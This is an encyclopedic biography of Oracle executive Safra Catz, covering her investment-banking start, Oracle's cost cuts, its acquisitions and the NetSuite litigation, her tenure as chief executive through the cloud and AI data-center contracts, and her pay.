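# Safra Catz: career from investment banker to Oracle chief executive and executive vice chair

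## Education, investment banking and rise at Oracle to 2014

Safra Catz (born 1961) is an Israeli-American business executive who was chief executive of the US software company Oracle for eleven years, at first jointly with Mark Hurd and then alone. Since September 22, 2025 she has been executive vice chair, a board member who ranks below the chair and still works for the company. Oracle announced the change to shareholders in its *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025). The company became known for its databases, which businesses and governments use to store and look up records. It also sells applications for jobs such as accounting and purchasing, and more recently cloud infrastructure, which lets customers rent computing power and storage in its data centers. Some customers use it to train and run AI models. Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977, was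 its chief executive until 2014 and is still its executive chair and chief technology officer. He owned about 24% of the shares in 2000, according to Oracle's *Proxy Statement* (2000). Catz has worked under him throughout her time at the company.

### From law school to software banking

Catz moved from Israel to Brookline, Massachusetts, at age six, when her father, a nuclear physicist, took a post at MIT. She graduated from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in 1983 and earned a law degree from the same university in 1986, after spending her final year of law school at Harvard. Both dates come from the Jewish Women's Archive's short online biography, *Safra Catz*.

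Catz never practiced law. In *The Enforcer*, a Fortune profile, Adam Lashinsky (2009) traces this decision to a summer internship, where she noticed that Wall Street lawyers took their orders from investment bankers. In 1986 she joined the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (DLJ) in New York.

A software banker at a firm like DLJ arranged sales of shares or bonds for software companies and advised them on buying competitors or selling themselves. Most of the fee depended on completing a deal, so the job combined financial modeling with courting executives who might not need a bank for years. Banks also employed analysts who published opinions on software shares, and a company choosing a bank cared a good deal about which analyst would cover it afterwards. DLJ had little standing in software when Catz took an interest in the field, and according to Lashinsky, she attached herself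 to the firm's top-rated software analyst, Scott Smith. Her clients came to include the Japanese technology group Softbank, the security software maker Symantec, and Oracle.

Catz became a senior vice president of DLJ in January 1994 and a managing director in February 1997, according to Oracle's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2001). In 1997 she also asked for a transfer to Silicon Valley to be closer to her clients, one of which hired her two years later.

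Catz's rivals did not expect her to rise so far. The famous technology bankers of the period were people like Frank Quattrone and Eff Martin, who brought Netscape and Microsoft to the stock market. Cristina Morgan, then a senior banker at Hambrecht & Quist, told Lashinsky that she had not seen Catz as someone who would one day run a business worth billions. Vince DiGiaimo, DLJ's chief administrative officer for many years, mostly remembered her persistence, saying she "wouldn't take no for an answer." Wharton Magazine, her business school's alumni publication, describes her as running DLJ's software business, which sounds grander but is consistent with the other accounts because the practice was modest. All these recollections come from people who already knew of her later success.

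### The cost cuts of 1999 to 2001

Catz joined Oracle in April 1999 as a senior vice president with no department and, at first, no office. She worked at a round table near Ellison's desk. Ray Lane, then Oracle's president, told Lashinsky that for a long while nobody knew what she was there for. An executive from the unit that sold to the federal government arranged a meeting to find out, and when she told him she was there to help Larry, he asked whether that meant collecting the laundry.

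Catz focused on Oracle's operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. In a 2008 speech at Stanford, which Lashinsky draws on heavily, she recalled that Oracle had been growing fast while its margin was around 22%. That would be very good in most industries, but it is poor in software because an extra copy of a program costs next to nothing to produce. She blamed the company's structure, describing Oracle as "70 little companies," each with its own leader.

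Catz began with the budgets, reviewing the units' figures and moving control over spending toward headquarters. Unit heads accepted this or left. Oracle could then standardize work across the units, and Catz's own example was customer support. Local offices had been offering support in local accents and at several price levels. Afterwards every customer paid the same price, lower than before, and got round-the-clock service from whichever product specialist answered. Nobody could negotiate a variation. Managers had a reason to cooperate because their bonuses depended on their divisions' profit. They had lost much of their independence, but cutting expenses could partly make up for it by increasing their bonuses.

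According to Lashinsky, the result was a $1.2 billion cut in operating expenses within a year of her arrival and a 35% margin the year after. These figures can be checked against Oracle's accounts, in which fiscal 1999 covers only her first two months because the fiscal year ends on May 31.

| Fiscal year | Revenue ($bn) | Operating expenses ($bn) | Operating income ($bn) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
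| 1997 | 5.68 | 4.42 | 1.26 | 22% |
| 1998 | 7.14 | 5.90 | 1.24 | 17% |
| 1999 | 8.83 | 6.95 | 1.87 | 21% |
| 2000 | 10.13 | 7.05 | 3.08 | 30% |
| 2001 | 10.86 | 7.08 | 3.78 | 35% |

Oracle's expenses rose in both years, by about $130 million in total, while revenue rose by $2.0 billion, so arithmetically the whole increase in operating income came from higher revenue. The $1.2 billion equals nearly 14% of fiscal 1999 revenue. Cutting expenses by that much with revenue unchanged would have raised the margin from 21% to 35%.

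But earlier sales growth had not raised the margin. Between fiscal 1997 and fiscal 1999, revenue rose 55% and the margin slipped by a point because costs kept pace. In fiscal 2000, costs grew more slowly than revenue. If expenses had grown by 18% again, as they had the year before, they would have reached $8.2 billion, about $1.15 billion more than Oracle actually spent. If they had grown only as fast as that year's revenue, the gap would have been about $0.9 billion. The $1.2 billion is probably real in the sense that it is roughly the spending Oracle avoided. Without the sales growth, though, holding down costs would have done little for the margin. Fiscal 2001 expenses set against fiscal 1999 revenue give a margin of just under 20%.

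The expense breakdown in Oracle's annual report fits Catz's account fairly well. About two-thirds of the gain in margin came from the cost of services, which covers support, consulting and training. That cost fell by $268 million over the two years, while research and development spending rose by $297 million. Oracle attributed the fall to reduced headcount and tighter control of spending, but also to a strong dollar, which made foreign costs look smaller, and to a change in what it sold. Support, the more profitable service, grew from 27% to 33% of revenue while consulting fell from 27% to 20%, a shift that raises the margin even without gains in efficiency. Consulting fell partly because Oracle was steering that work to outside firms.

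Wharton Magazine uses different years, giving a margin of 21% in 1999 and 40% in fiscal 2006. The 1999 figure agrees with the accounts (Catz's 22% is closer to fiscal 1997). The 2006 figure is much less useful for judging the cuts, because by then Oracle had bought PeopleSoft and changed substantially. The magazine also says Oracle's free spending ended after the technology boom, but two-thirds of the rise to 35% came in fiscal 2000, most of which fell within the boom. Quarterly figures also need care. Oracle's *Q4 Earnings per Share $0.15, Operating Margin 40%, FY2001 Revenue $11 Billion* (2001) gives a 40% margin in its headline, but the last quarter is regularly the company's best, and the margin in the first quarter of the same year was 29%.

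It is harder to tell how much of this was Catz's doing, because other people presented it at the time. In about June 1999, when she had been at Oracle for about two months, Ellison announced that the company would cut costs by $1 billion in 18 months by moving its business onto the internet, as reported in E-Commerce Times' *Oracle To Cut Costs by $1 Billion*. In October 2000 Gary Bloom, an executive vice president, told Oracle's annual conference that savings had passed $1 billion. According to IT World Canada, Bloom credited common practices in personnel, purchasing and accounting, which had let Oracle fold 44 data centers into one and 97 email servers into two. Management, a New Zealand business magazine, described the finance chief, Jeff Henley, as directing the operation, and Henley said the work had started in the finance department several years earlier. Oracle's marketing head, Mark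 Jarvis, told Gifford of the New Zealand Herald that each customer support phone call cost the company $351.

Oracle also had a commercial reason to talk about the savings, because it was selling the software it had used to achieve them. Some analysts suspected that the billion was a marketing device, but Bloom insisted it was real. Oracle still credits the billion to its own applications in the timeline on its website.

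The evidence that Catz was behind the cuts comes largely from a speech she gave nine years later. One document from the period does support her, the 2001 annual report, which lists her as responsible for "global business practices," the job of making 70 units work alike. The fairest reading is that Ellison set the target, Henley had already begun centralizing, and Catz made the unit heads go along with it. Her part may well have been the hardest, since Henley thought the politics of getting every organization to accept common practices was harder than the technology.

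### Posts from 1999 to 2014

Catz's titles were slow to reflect the work she was doing. The dates below come from the 2001 annual report and Oracle's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2011), except for the two that end in 2014, which come from *Safra A. Catz*, a Walt Disney Company biography from her time on its board.

| Period | Post at Oracle |
|---|---|
| April to October 1999 | Senior vice president |
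| From November 1999 | Executive vice president |
| From October 2001 | Member of the board |
| January 2004 to 2014 | President |
| April to July 2005 | Interim chief financial officer |
| November 2005 to September 2008 | Chief financial officer |
| April 2011 to 2014 | Chief financial officer, second term |

Several people ranked above Catz in 1999, but most of them soon left. Lane left in 2000. That fall, a Fortune reporter found Ellison receiving visitors in Lane's old office, a scene retold in Fortune's *What drives Larry Ellison* (2026). Bloom, whom analysts had expected to succeed Lane, also left. Catz was not among the eight board nominees in September 2000, but she was a director by October 2001.

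Catz shared the title of president, first with Charles Phillips, a Wall Street software analyst whom Ellison hired in 2003, shortly before Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft. Phillips ran sales. According to *The Larry, Mark and Safra show at Oracle* (Lashinsky, 2010), Catz ran finance, acquisitions and what most companies would call operations, while Ellison kept engineering and anything else that interested him. Phillips resigned in September 2010, and Mark Hurd, recently ousted as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, replaced him as co-president the same day. By 2011 Catz ran all operations except product development, sales and marketing, consulting, the units serving particular industries, and support, which had been her showpiece in 1999.

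### Two readings of her power

This list does not show how much Catz decided for herself. Lashinsky's 2009 profile in Fortune took up that question, but Catz, Ellison and other Oracle executives declined the magazine's repeated requests for comment. Lashinsky relied on Catz's speeches and on interviews with dozens of people who had dealt with her, many of whom would not be named.

Catz can be seen as Larry Ellison's enforcer, whose real job was to make sure everyone followed his policies. The strongest evidence for this comes from Larry Hagewood, who had sold a billing-software company to Oracle. Hagewood wanted to keep paying his consultants a fixed daily meal allowance, which Ellison had banned, and spent two hours explaining to Catz what the ban would cost his business. She refused to make an exception. "It was not the Larry way," Hagewood said. Behnam Tabrizi, a Stanford professor who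 had consulted for Oracle, remembered a lunch at which she would take calls only from Ellison.

Others thought that she more or less ran Oracle. The chief executive of another technology company, unnamed, told Lashinsky so, and said that when he and Ellison got stuck on something, Ellison would call Catz. A former senior Oracle executive, also unnamed, estimated that 98% of the time she acted first and told Ellison afterwards, and that the other 2% of the time she asked him what he wanted. A participant in an early meeting said that when Ellison tried to slip out, Catz caught him by the arm and told him to stay, and he sat down again. In a documented episode from April 2009, when the computer maker Sun Microsystems was weighing Oracle's offer, its chief executive telephoned Catz to ask for more money, and she turned him down.

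The bolder claims here come from anonymous sources, and the Sun call is weaker evidence than it seems. Catz was in charge of carrying out acquisitions, so she was the natural person to phone about the price, whoever had set it. Hagewood gave his name, but he left Oracle after a year and had lost the argument he was describing. Still, the two sets of testimony conflict less than they appear to, because an executive who knows someone else's policies well enough can settle 98% of matters without asking and still be applying those policies. Timothy Chou, who used to run Oracle's online-software business, recalled people opening with "Well, Larry says," and Catz replying, "Not to me he hasn't." She could overrule colleagues this way because she spoke to Ellison constantly and they did not, so her power, though real, depended on him.

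In 2009, someone familiar with the thinking of Oracle's independent directors told Lashinsky that if Ellison left suddenly, Phillips was more likely than Catz to succeed him because Phillips was better liked and better known to customers. Ellison disagreed, at least in conversation. Business Insider's *This Story About Safra Catz Stopping Larry Ellison In A Meeting* quotes him as saying, "If I dropped dead tomorrow, Safra Catz would be CEO of Oracle." Catz had told Forbes that she did not want the job. CRN's *Safra Catz, Co-President and CFO, Oracle* (2006) repeated her denial but suggested that she might be posturing.

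Lashinsky himself leaned toward the first reading. Six days after the profile appeared online, he wrote in *Silicon Valley's most underrated CEO* (2009) that a summer of reporting on Catz had mainly shown him how good Ellison was at his job, which included having the sense to hire a deputy who got things done. Five years later, Ellison gave up the title of chief executive, and Catz and Hurd took it jointly. Fortune's *Larry Ellison quits sort of* (2014) predicted that little would change, because Catz had been running finance, legal affairs and manufacturing for him for years.

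## Acquisitions from PeopleSoft to Cerner

### Why Oracle began buying rivals

For years Ellison dismissed acquisitions because he believed Oracle got more for its money from its own research. In 2003 he changed his mind and said publicly that the software industry had matured, so the best growth would now come from combining companies.

The argument is strongest for enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, the large packages companies use for accounting, payroll and purchasing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order Thereon* (2004), a ruling on Oracle's first big purchase, puts license and maintenance fees at only 10 to 15% of what a customer spends on installing such a system. Most of the rest goes on training, consulting and connecting the system to older programs. A customer who has paid for all that rarely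 switches to a slightly better product. Oracle could work for years on a superior product and win few customers, but buying a competitor brought in its customers at once.

In *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware judge Sam Glasscock described how Oracle assessed acquisition targets. Doug Kehring, who took over the acquisitions department in 2006, gave it a standard method. His staff kept files on possible targets and built a five-year model for each serious one, showing the revenue and costs it would add to Oracle. They projected revenue from the target's past sales, leaving out anything Oracle might sell alongside, but counted savings such as free use of Oracle's database. By the 2010s, Catz and Hurd supplied the final inputs. The staff also looked at the prices of similar companies and calculated whether the deal would raise Oracle's earnings per share.

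This approach was cautious about sales but relied on Oracle's ability to cut the target's costs, which was Catz's specialty. Oracle completed 111 acquisitions between 2006 and 2015. It also kept writing its own software, but Fusion, its cloud ERP package, took about ten years to develop.

### PeopleSoft

In June 2003 Catz was on her exercise bike at home when CNBC reported that PeopleSoft, a rival best known for personnel software, had agreed to merge with J.D. Edwards, another software maker. At 7:30 a.m. she emailed Ellison, "Now would be a good time to launch on PeopleSoft." He replied 13 minutes later that he had been thinking the same thing. Lashinsky took the exchange from a Harvard Law School case study.

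The email is good evidence that Catz proposed the timing, but weaker evidence that she picked the target, since neither correspondent needed to explain what "launch" meant. Wharton Magazine credits her with driving the whole takeover, but the change of strategy was Ellison's. Phillips had just arrived with an analyst's knowledge of the software companies, though Lashinsky does not connect him with any step in the bid. Catz was an executive vice president when the bid began and became president halfway through.

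On June 6, 2003, Oracle announced that it would offer PeopleSoft's shareholders $16 a share in cash, according to CCBN StreetEvents' *Oracle Conference Call* (2003), a transcript of that morning's investor call. The bid became hostile, meaning that PeopleSoft's board opposed it. The board rejected five prices before accepting a sixth, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Oracle, PeopleSoft Settle Takeover Battle* (2004).

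| Date | Oracle's offer per share | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2003 | $16.00 | Opening bid |
| June 2003 | $19.50 | First increase |
| February 2004 | $26.00 | Shortly before the antitrust suit |
| May 2004 | $21.00 | Cut, with Oracle citing PeopleSoft's falling share price |
| November 1, 2004 | $24.00 | Oracle's "best and final" offer |
| December 13, 2004 | $26.50 | PeopleSoft's board agrees |

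The Justice Department and ten states sued on February 26, 2004 to stop Oracle's purchase of PeopleSoft under the Clayton Act, which forbids mergers likely to reduce competition substantially. Their case depended on defining the market narrowly, as "high function" personnel and financial software for large, complex enterprises in the United States. Under that definition, the only serious sellers were Oracle, PeopleSoft and the German company SAP, and the merger would reduce them to two.

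Judge Vaughn Walker ruled for Oracle on September 9, after a trial that summer. He found that "high function software" had no recognized meaning in the industry and that sellers drew the line between large and mid-sized customers in different places. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oracle Can Pursue Hostile Bid for PeopleSoft, Judge Decides*, he also concluded that the biggest customers bought essentially the same programs as much smaller firms. Datamation reported that the government had failed to justify leaving out mid-market sellers, specialists in a single type of program, and firms that run payroll for their customers. The government also had not shown that competition stopped at the US border. The department had weakened its own case shortly after suing, when it chose financial software for its own use from AMS, a company outside the three it claimed were competitors, over the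 products of all three.

Catz testified at the trial, and Walker relied on her evidence that large customers usually buy bundles and rarely buy the core finance or personnel programs on their own. This made it harder to treat those programs as a separate market. Once Walker had rejected the government's market definition, its predictions of harm were difficult to prove. JURIST's *US v. Oracle Corporation [CA]* (2004) quotes his conclusions that the government had not shown that Oracle and SAP would tacitly divide up customers, or that Oracle could profitably raise prices where it had competed most closely with PeopleSoft. The Justice Department (2004) said in a statement that day that it was disappointed and still believed the evidence supported its case.

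European regulators cleared the purchase on October 26, which left PeopleSoft's board as the main obstacle. After Oracle offered $24 a share, shareholders formally offered to sell it about 60% of the shares, according to *Oracle, PeopleSoft Begin Work on Joint Version of Software*. That was not enough to complete the deal, because PeopleSoft had a "poison pill," a plan to issue discounted new shares to other shareholders if a hostile buyer's stake grew too large. Oracle prepared to nominate four directors to PeopleSoft's board, according to the timeline in InternetNews' *Oracle’s dogged pursuit of PeopleSoft*.

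Oracle then raised a price that it had called final. EDUCAUSE's *Oracle buys PeopleSoft for $10 billion* explains that Oracle's executives had finally seen PeopleSoft's accounts and found the company more profitable than they had estimated. The higher price also persuaded PeopleSoft's directors to agree to the sale. They had argued that the company was worth more than $31 a share to Oracle, but they accepted 50 cents a share more than the offer they had rejected in February. Their resistance gained shareholders $10.50 a share over the opening bid, though Oracle was also buying a larger company, because PeopleSoft had acquired J.D. Edwards in the meantime.

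Published totals for the deal range from $10.3 billion to $10.6 billion. In *Amendment No. 82 to Schedule TO-T* (2004), a securities filing, Oracle valued the existing shares at $9.96 billion and said it would need up to about $10.3 billion, including fees and the further shares it expected PeopleSoft to issue. That figure is right for the deal as agreed, but the final cost was probably a little higher. By January 6, 2005, shareholders had tendered about 388.7 million shares, more than 97% of the total, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Oracle to Close Acquisition of PeopleSoft* (2005). At $26.50 each, those shares cost $10.3 billion, and the remaining few percent would have raised the cost to between $10.5 billion and $10.6 billion, close to the figure in Wharton Magazine.

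Oracle closed the purchase on January 7, 2005, and it became the second-largest seller of business management software, behind SAP.

### Siebel, BEA and Sun

Oracle agreed to buy Siebel Systems later in 2005 for $5.85 billion. Siebel specialized in sales and customer relations software, and witnesses at the PeopleSoft trial had rated its product at least as good as those in the big suites. In 2008 Oracle bought BEA Systems, which made the software layer that connects business applications to databases, for about $8.5 billion. Ellison again began with a hostile bid, and BEA agreed to sell months later.

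Sun Microsystems was a bigger departure because it made server computers, and Oracle had never sold hardware. Sun also owned Java, a programming technology that Oracle and IBM both depended on, and MySQL, a database that competed with Oracle's at the low end of the market. IBM had been negotiating to buy Sun. Oracle bid $9.50 a share, 40 cents more than IBM. The bid valued Sun at $7.4 billion, or $5.6 billion net of its cash and debt.

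Sun's directors met on Saturday, April 18, 2009, to choose between two bids. During the meeting, Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, called Catz instead of Ellison to propose a higher price. According to a later securities filing, Catz told him it "would not be acceptable to Oracle." The board accepted Oracle's offer of $9.50 a share, which was still higher than the only other bid, and the companies announced the deal on Monday.

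### NetSuite

NetSuite sold ERP software over the internet, mostly to small and mid-sized companies, a market where Oracle's Fusion was weak. Ellison had co-founded it in 1998 with Evan Goldberg, a former Oracle employee. When Oracle bought it in 2016 for about $9.4 billion, Ellison owned 39.8% of NetSuite and 28.4% of Oracle, excluding his family's holdings. For each extra dollar Oracle paid, he would receive about 40 cents as a NetSuite shareholder and bear about 28 cents of the cost as an Oracle shareholder, leaving him about 11 cents better off.

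Oracle shareholders sued in 2017, alleging that Ellison, with Catz's help, had caused the company to overpay for NetSuite. Bloomberg Law's *Larry Ellison Defeats Conflict Claim on Oracle-NetSuite Deal* (2023) gives the alleged overpayment as $3 billion, which would have been worth roughly $340 million to Ellison.

Ellison had long said openly that Oracle should buy NetSuite one day, but when he discussed it with Hurd and Catz in February 2015, he strongly opposed doing it then. NetSuite was expensive, and he feared that buying it would confuse customers just as Fusion was starting to sell. Hurd was in favor, and Catz was neutral or slightly opposed. By January 2016, Fusion was better established and the shares of cloud software companies had fallen. Ellison told Catz he would not object, and he left the room when the board discussed the acquisition. The other directors asked Catz and Hurd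 to find out whether NetSuite was interested, without discussing price.

In March the board gave the negotiations to a special committee of independent directors because another director had a personal interest in the deal. Its members were Renée James, a former Intel executive, Leon Panetta, a former US defense secretary, and George Conrades, who had spent his career selling computers and software. The committee hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, which would earn $17 million if Oracle bought NetSuite and $1 million if it did not. This gave the bank a reason to favor a deal, but the committee preferred it to a fee that Oracle would owe in full even if it bought nothing.

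Catz and her colleagues advised opening at $100 a share and set a limit of $110, above which the purchase would no longer be accretive. NetSuite asked for $125. The committee offered $106, and when NetSuite lowered its price only to $120, Catz recommended making no counteroffer. The committee agreed, and for two weeks the deal seemed to be over. NetSuite returned after the Brexit vote unsettled the markets.

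After a disappointing quarter at NetSuite, Catz lowered her forecasts for the company. She showed them to the committee on July 12, and the committee told NetSuite that Oracle's offer was still $106. NetSuite came down to $111. After Panetta pointed out that NetSuite's sales always came in unevenly, Catz admitted that lowering the forecasts had been an analytical mistake, and on July 13 she presented the original forecasts to the committee again. She suggested offering $108.50, and the committee made a final offer of $109, which NetSuite accepted the same day.

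NetSuite's largest outside shareholder, T. Rowe Price, held out for $133 a share. Catz opposed paying "a single penny more," Oracle's banker recalled. Holders of 53.2% of the shares not connected with Ellison or NetSuite's management accepted Oracle's offer, just over the majority the deal required, and the acquisition closed on November 7, 2016.

The lawsuit took much longer. In 2018, Oracle's board set up a second committee to investigate the claims, with the power to dismiss them or pursue them itself. According to *The Final Chapter* (2025), an account by Sidley, the law firm that represented James, the committee tried to settle the case through mediation and then handed it back to the shareholders. Glasscock heard the trial over ten days in July and August 2022.

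Delaware courts normally defer to directors' decisions under the business judgment rule. The shareholders wanted the much stricter entire fairness test, which would have required Ellison and Catz to show that both the process and the price were fair. To get it, the shareholders had to prove that Ellison controlled Oracle or the deal, or that he and Catz had misled the committee.

The evidence most awkward for Catz concerned a dinner on January 19, 2016 with NetSuite's chief executive, Zachary Nelson, soon after the board had told her not to discuss price. Nelson testified that he asked for a multiple of revenue like the one SAP had paid for Concur, another software company. When Catz asked what this meant per share, he said, he guessed $100 or $125, and he remembered her replying that it was a big number. Catz testified that she did not believe Concur had come up at dinner. Glasscock found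 that Nelson had mentioned the multiple but that the two had not negotiated.

Catz never told the committee about Nelson's request or about two phone calls with Goldberg, who was reluctant to sell. In the first call, she assured him that NetSuite would stay independent within Oracle. She said the second was about his fear that Ellison was angry with him, partly because he had not been invited to Ellison's cherry blossom party. Glasscock wrote that she should have reported the request and the calls. He did not think the omissions had distorted the committee's work, because Moelis had separately arrived at $100 as the opening bid, and promises the committee did not know about could not have weakened its bargaining.

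The shareholders also accused Catz of hiding how fiercely the two companies competed and of inflating the forecasts. They argued that Fusion was about to crush NetSuite among larger customers, so Oracle had paid for business it would soon have won anyway. An Oracle presentation from August 2016 partly supported this, showing that Oracle won 75% of its contests with NetSuite for larger customers and 58% for mid-sized ones. But over six quarters Oracle appeared in only about 11% of some 9,000 NetSuite sales opportunities and won less than a quarter of those. Glasscock concluded that the companies competed only marginally.

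This seemed inconsistent with what Kehring had written while preparing for the deal's antitrust review. He warned colleagues not to suggest that the two companies served separate markets, because Oracle had argued against dividing the market that way since the PeopleSoft deal. In Delaware, however, the limited overlap between the companies helped the defense.

Oracle's later budget for NetSuite looked different from the acquisition model Catz had shown the committee. Glasscock accepted that the two served different purposes, since a budget includes a new unit's share of existing costs, such as office space, while an acquisition model counts only Oracle's additional spending.

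Much of the case concerned whether Catz could act independently of Ellison. The shareholders quoted a 2019 interview in which she called him the leader, described herself and Hurd as editors of his vision, and said, "Don't let titles fool you." Against this, Glasscock cited a planned cloud partnership with Microsoft. Catz had shut it down, and Ellison needed a year to persuade her to accept it. Glasscock also noted that her advice on NetSuite had repeatedly put at risk a deal from which Ellison stood to gain. That advice is strong evidence that she was not trying to raise the price for him, but weaker evidence of whether she would have opposed the purchase itself, which Ellison had wanted for years.

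Glasscock ruled for Ellison and Catz on May 12, 2023, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment on January 21, 2025. Bardash (2025), in *Oracle-NetSuite Deal Gets OK From Delaware Supreme Court*, quotes Chief Justice Collins Seitz as writing that the shareholders had not argued that the findings on Ellison's control were clearly wrong, and that the court does not weigh evidence on appeal. Glasscock had used five conditions to decide whether the committee had been defrauded, but the justices asked only whether an executive had misled the board, for instance by withholding important information. Reynolds (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Ruling*, reports that Seitz doubted that Ellison should have told the committee his plans for NetSuite. One reason, according to Sidley, is that the shareholders could then have accused him of trying to influence the committee.

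The rulings cleared Catz of disloyalty but did not settle whether NetSuite was worth $109 a share, which neither court had to decide under the business judgment rule.

### Cerner

Oracle made its largest purchase in June 2022, paying about $28 billion for Cerner, a maker of electronic records systems for hospitals. Announcing the deal in December 2021, Catz called healthcare the largest industry market in the world and predicted that Cerner would add to Oracle's growth for years as Oracle expanded Cerner's business into more countries. Ellison had a more ambitious plan to build a national database of patient records.

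The early results fell short of Catz's forecast. In fiscal 2024 she told investors that Cerner was holding back Oracle's growth while its customers moved to the cloud. Oracle also inherited Cerner's troubled contract to replace the records system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In April 2023 the department halted new installations until the system worked properly at the hospitals that already had it, and later scheduled the next installations for 2026.

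## Chief executive from 2014, executive vice chair from 2025

### Two chief executives

When Catz and Hurd became joint chief executives in September 2014, Ellison became executive chair and chief technology officer. Hurd ran sales, service and the units serving particular industries, while Catz ran finance, legal affairs and operations, including manufacturing. Oracle's engineers continued to report to Ellison. Catz and Hurd now reported to the board, which Ellison chaired, but hardly anyone else at the company got a new boss.

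Oracle had good practical reasons to have two chief executives. Catz and Hurd had divided the company along roughly these lines since 2010. Hurd had made his career in sales, while Catz knew the budgets and the acquisitions, so neither was an obvious replacement for the other. Promoting only one might well have led the other to leave.

The drawback of having two chief executives of equal rank was that Ellison would likely have to settle arguments between departments, which is a large part of a chief executive's job. For example, sales might want a discount that finance wouldn't allow. The division also made it hard to hold anyone responsible for the cloud business, since Hurd sold the services, Catz paid for the data centers and Ellison's engineers designed what ran in them. But a single chief executive without control of engineering would have had much the same problem, as Catz did after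 2019.

On September 11, 2019, Oracle announced that Hurd was taking medical leave, and Catz and Ellison covered his duties. Hurd died on October 18, and in December Ellison said that Oracle would not name a second chief executive. Catz held the title alone for almost six years. She was also the principal financial officer. At most companies, two people in these roles each certify the accounts to the US securities regulator, but at Oracle Catz now certified them in both roles.

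### From licenses to cloud services

In 2014 Oracle still made most of its money from licenses and support. A customer paid a large sum to use a program indefinitely, then about 22% of that sum every year for updates and help, and ran the program on its own computers. A cloud customer pays a subscription instead, and Oracle runs the program in its data centers.

A software company that moves its customers to the cloud quickly can look as if it is shrinking. Suppose an Oracle customer can either buy a license for $1 million, with support at $220,000 a year, or subscribe for $500,000 a year. Over five years the subscription brings in more, $2.5 million against $2.1 million. But in the first year it brings in $500,000 instead of $1.22 million, and Oracle has to pay for the computers.

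| Fiscal year | Revenue ($bn) | Cloud revenue ($bn) | Capital spending ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 38.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 39.1 | Not reported separately | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 57.4 | 24.5 | 21.2 |
| 2026 | 67.4 | 34.0 | 55.7 |

Revenue grew by only 2% between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2020, even though Oracle bought NetSuite in between. The operating margin was about 36% in both years. The switch to subscriptions explains some of the stagnation, but Oracle was also spending very little on data centers. Microsoft's capital spending in fiscal 2020 was about $15 billion, nearly ten times Oracle's.

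Oracle spent far more on its own shares. From the start of fiscal 2016 to the end of fiscal 2025, it reduced the number outstanding by 35%. Oracle's 2025 proxy statement reports that it bought back 2.2 billion shares at an average price of $54.06, or about $119 billion in total. The board authorizes buybacks, but Catz shares responsibility for them as the executive in charge of finance. The price looks good in hindsight, but the buybacks left Oracle with less cash and more debt when it later had to build data centers quickly.

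In 2018 Oracle stopped reporting cloud revenue separately and combined it with license support, which made the transition harder to follow. That August a Florida firefighters' pension fund sued Oracle, Catz, Hurd and other executives. It alleged that Oracle had audited customers' use of its software, threatened them with penalties, and waived the penalties if they bought cloud subscriptions they did not want. According to the suit, investors had been led to think the demand was real. Oracle settled in 2022 for $17.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

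Revenue began growing again after 2020 and rose by 47% over the next five years, though Cerner probably accounts for about a third of the increase. The operating margin fell to 31%.

### The AI contracts

The largest change came at the end of Catz's tenure. AI companies need thousands of specialized processors wired together in one place, and Oracle's cloud design suited that need. Oracle typically leases a building, buys the equipment to fill it, and rents out the computing power. Customers pay as they use the machines, so Oracle has to find most of the money well before the revenue arrives.

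On September 9, 2025, Oracle reported that its remaining performance obligations, or contracted revenue it had not yet earned, had risen from $138 billion at the end of May to $455 billion at the end of August. Catz said the company had signed four multibillion-dollar contracts with three customers. Revenue for the three months to August was $14.9 billion, including $7.2 billion from the cloud, and capital spending was $8.5 billion.

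Oracle's backlog grew by $317 billion in a single quarter, more than five times the company's annual revenue. Most of the increase came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under a contract reported to be worth about $300 billion over roughly five years. OpenAI was losing money at the time, and its revenue was far below the contract's average of about $60 billion a year. It had made a firm commitment, but would have to grow enormously or keep raising money to honor it.

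Catz also published a forecast that cloud infrastructure revenue would grow from about $10 billion in fiscal 2025 to $18 billion in fiscal 2026 and $144 billion in fiscal 2030.

As chief executive, Catz was responsible for all of Oracle's operations "apart from product development and engineering," according to the proxy statement, a large exception for a technology company. Clay Magouyrk, an engineer who came from Amazon's cloud division in 2014, oversaw the design of the second-generation cloud that AI customers now rent. Ellison directed engineering overall. When he announced Catz's successors, he credited Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia, who ran Oracle's industry-specific applications, with committing their businesses to AI a few years earlier.

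Catz handled the contracts and finances. She presented the forecasts and told investors how much Oracle would spend, explaining that most of it would go on revenue-earning equipment rather than land or buildings. She did not always push the cloud business forward; for example, she long resisted the Microsoft partnership. The board's compensation committee nevertheless called her leadership critical to the change from licenses to cloud services when it explained her pay, without identifying a particular decision.

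### Pay and share sales

Oracle reported Catz's pay as $138.2 million for fiscal 2022 and $1.1 million for fiscal 2025. Her salary was $950,000 in both years. The difference came mostly from an option award that Oracle made in July 2017.

The award gave her the right to buy up to 17.5 million shares at $51.13 each, in seven equal blocks. She would earn one block if the share price averaged at least $80 for 30 days. Each of the other six required Oracle to increase its market value and meet an operating target, such as $10 billion of annual revenue from online applications. By the original deadline of May 31, 2022, she had earned only the block tied to the share price. During fiscal 2022 the compensation committee extended the deadline by three years.

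US companies must report an option award's estimated value in the year they grant it, and any added value if they change its terms. The extension added $129.3 million to Catz's reported pay for fiscal 2022. The award added nothing to her reported pay in later years, even as it became far more valuable. To capture yearly changes in the value of awards, regulators also require a measure called "compensation actually paid," which, despite its name, is not the amount an executive receives.

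| Fiscal year | Reported pay ($m) | "Compensation actually paid" ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.6 | 40.4 |
| 2022 | 138.2 | 139.2 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 304.1 |
| 2024 | 6.5 | 94.3 |
| 2025 | 1.1 | 461.8 |

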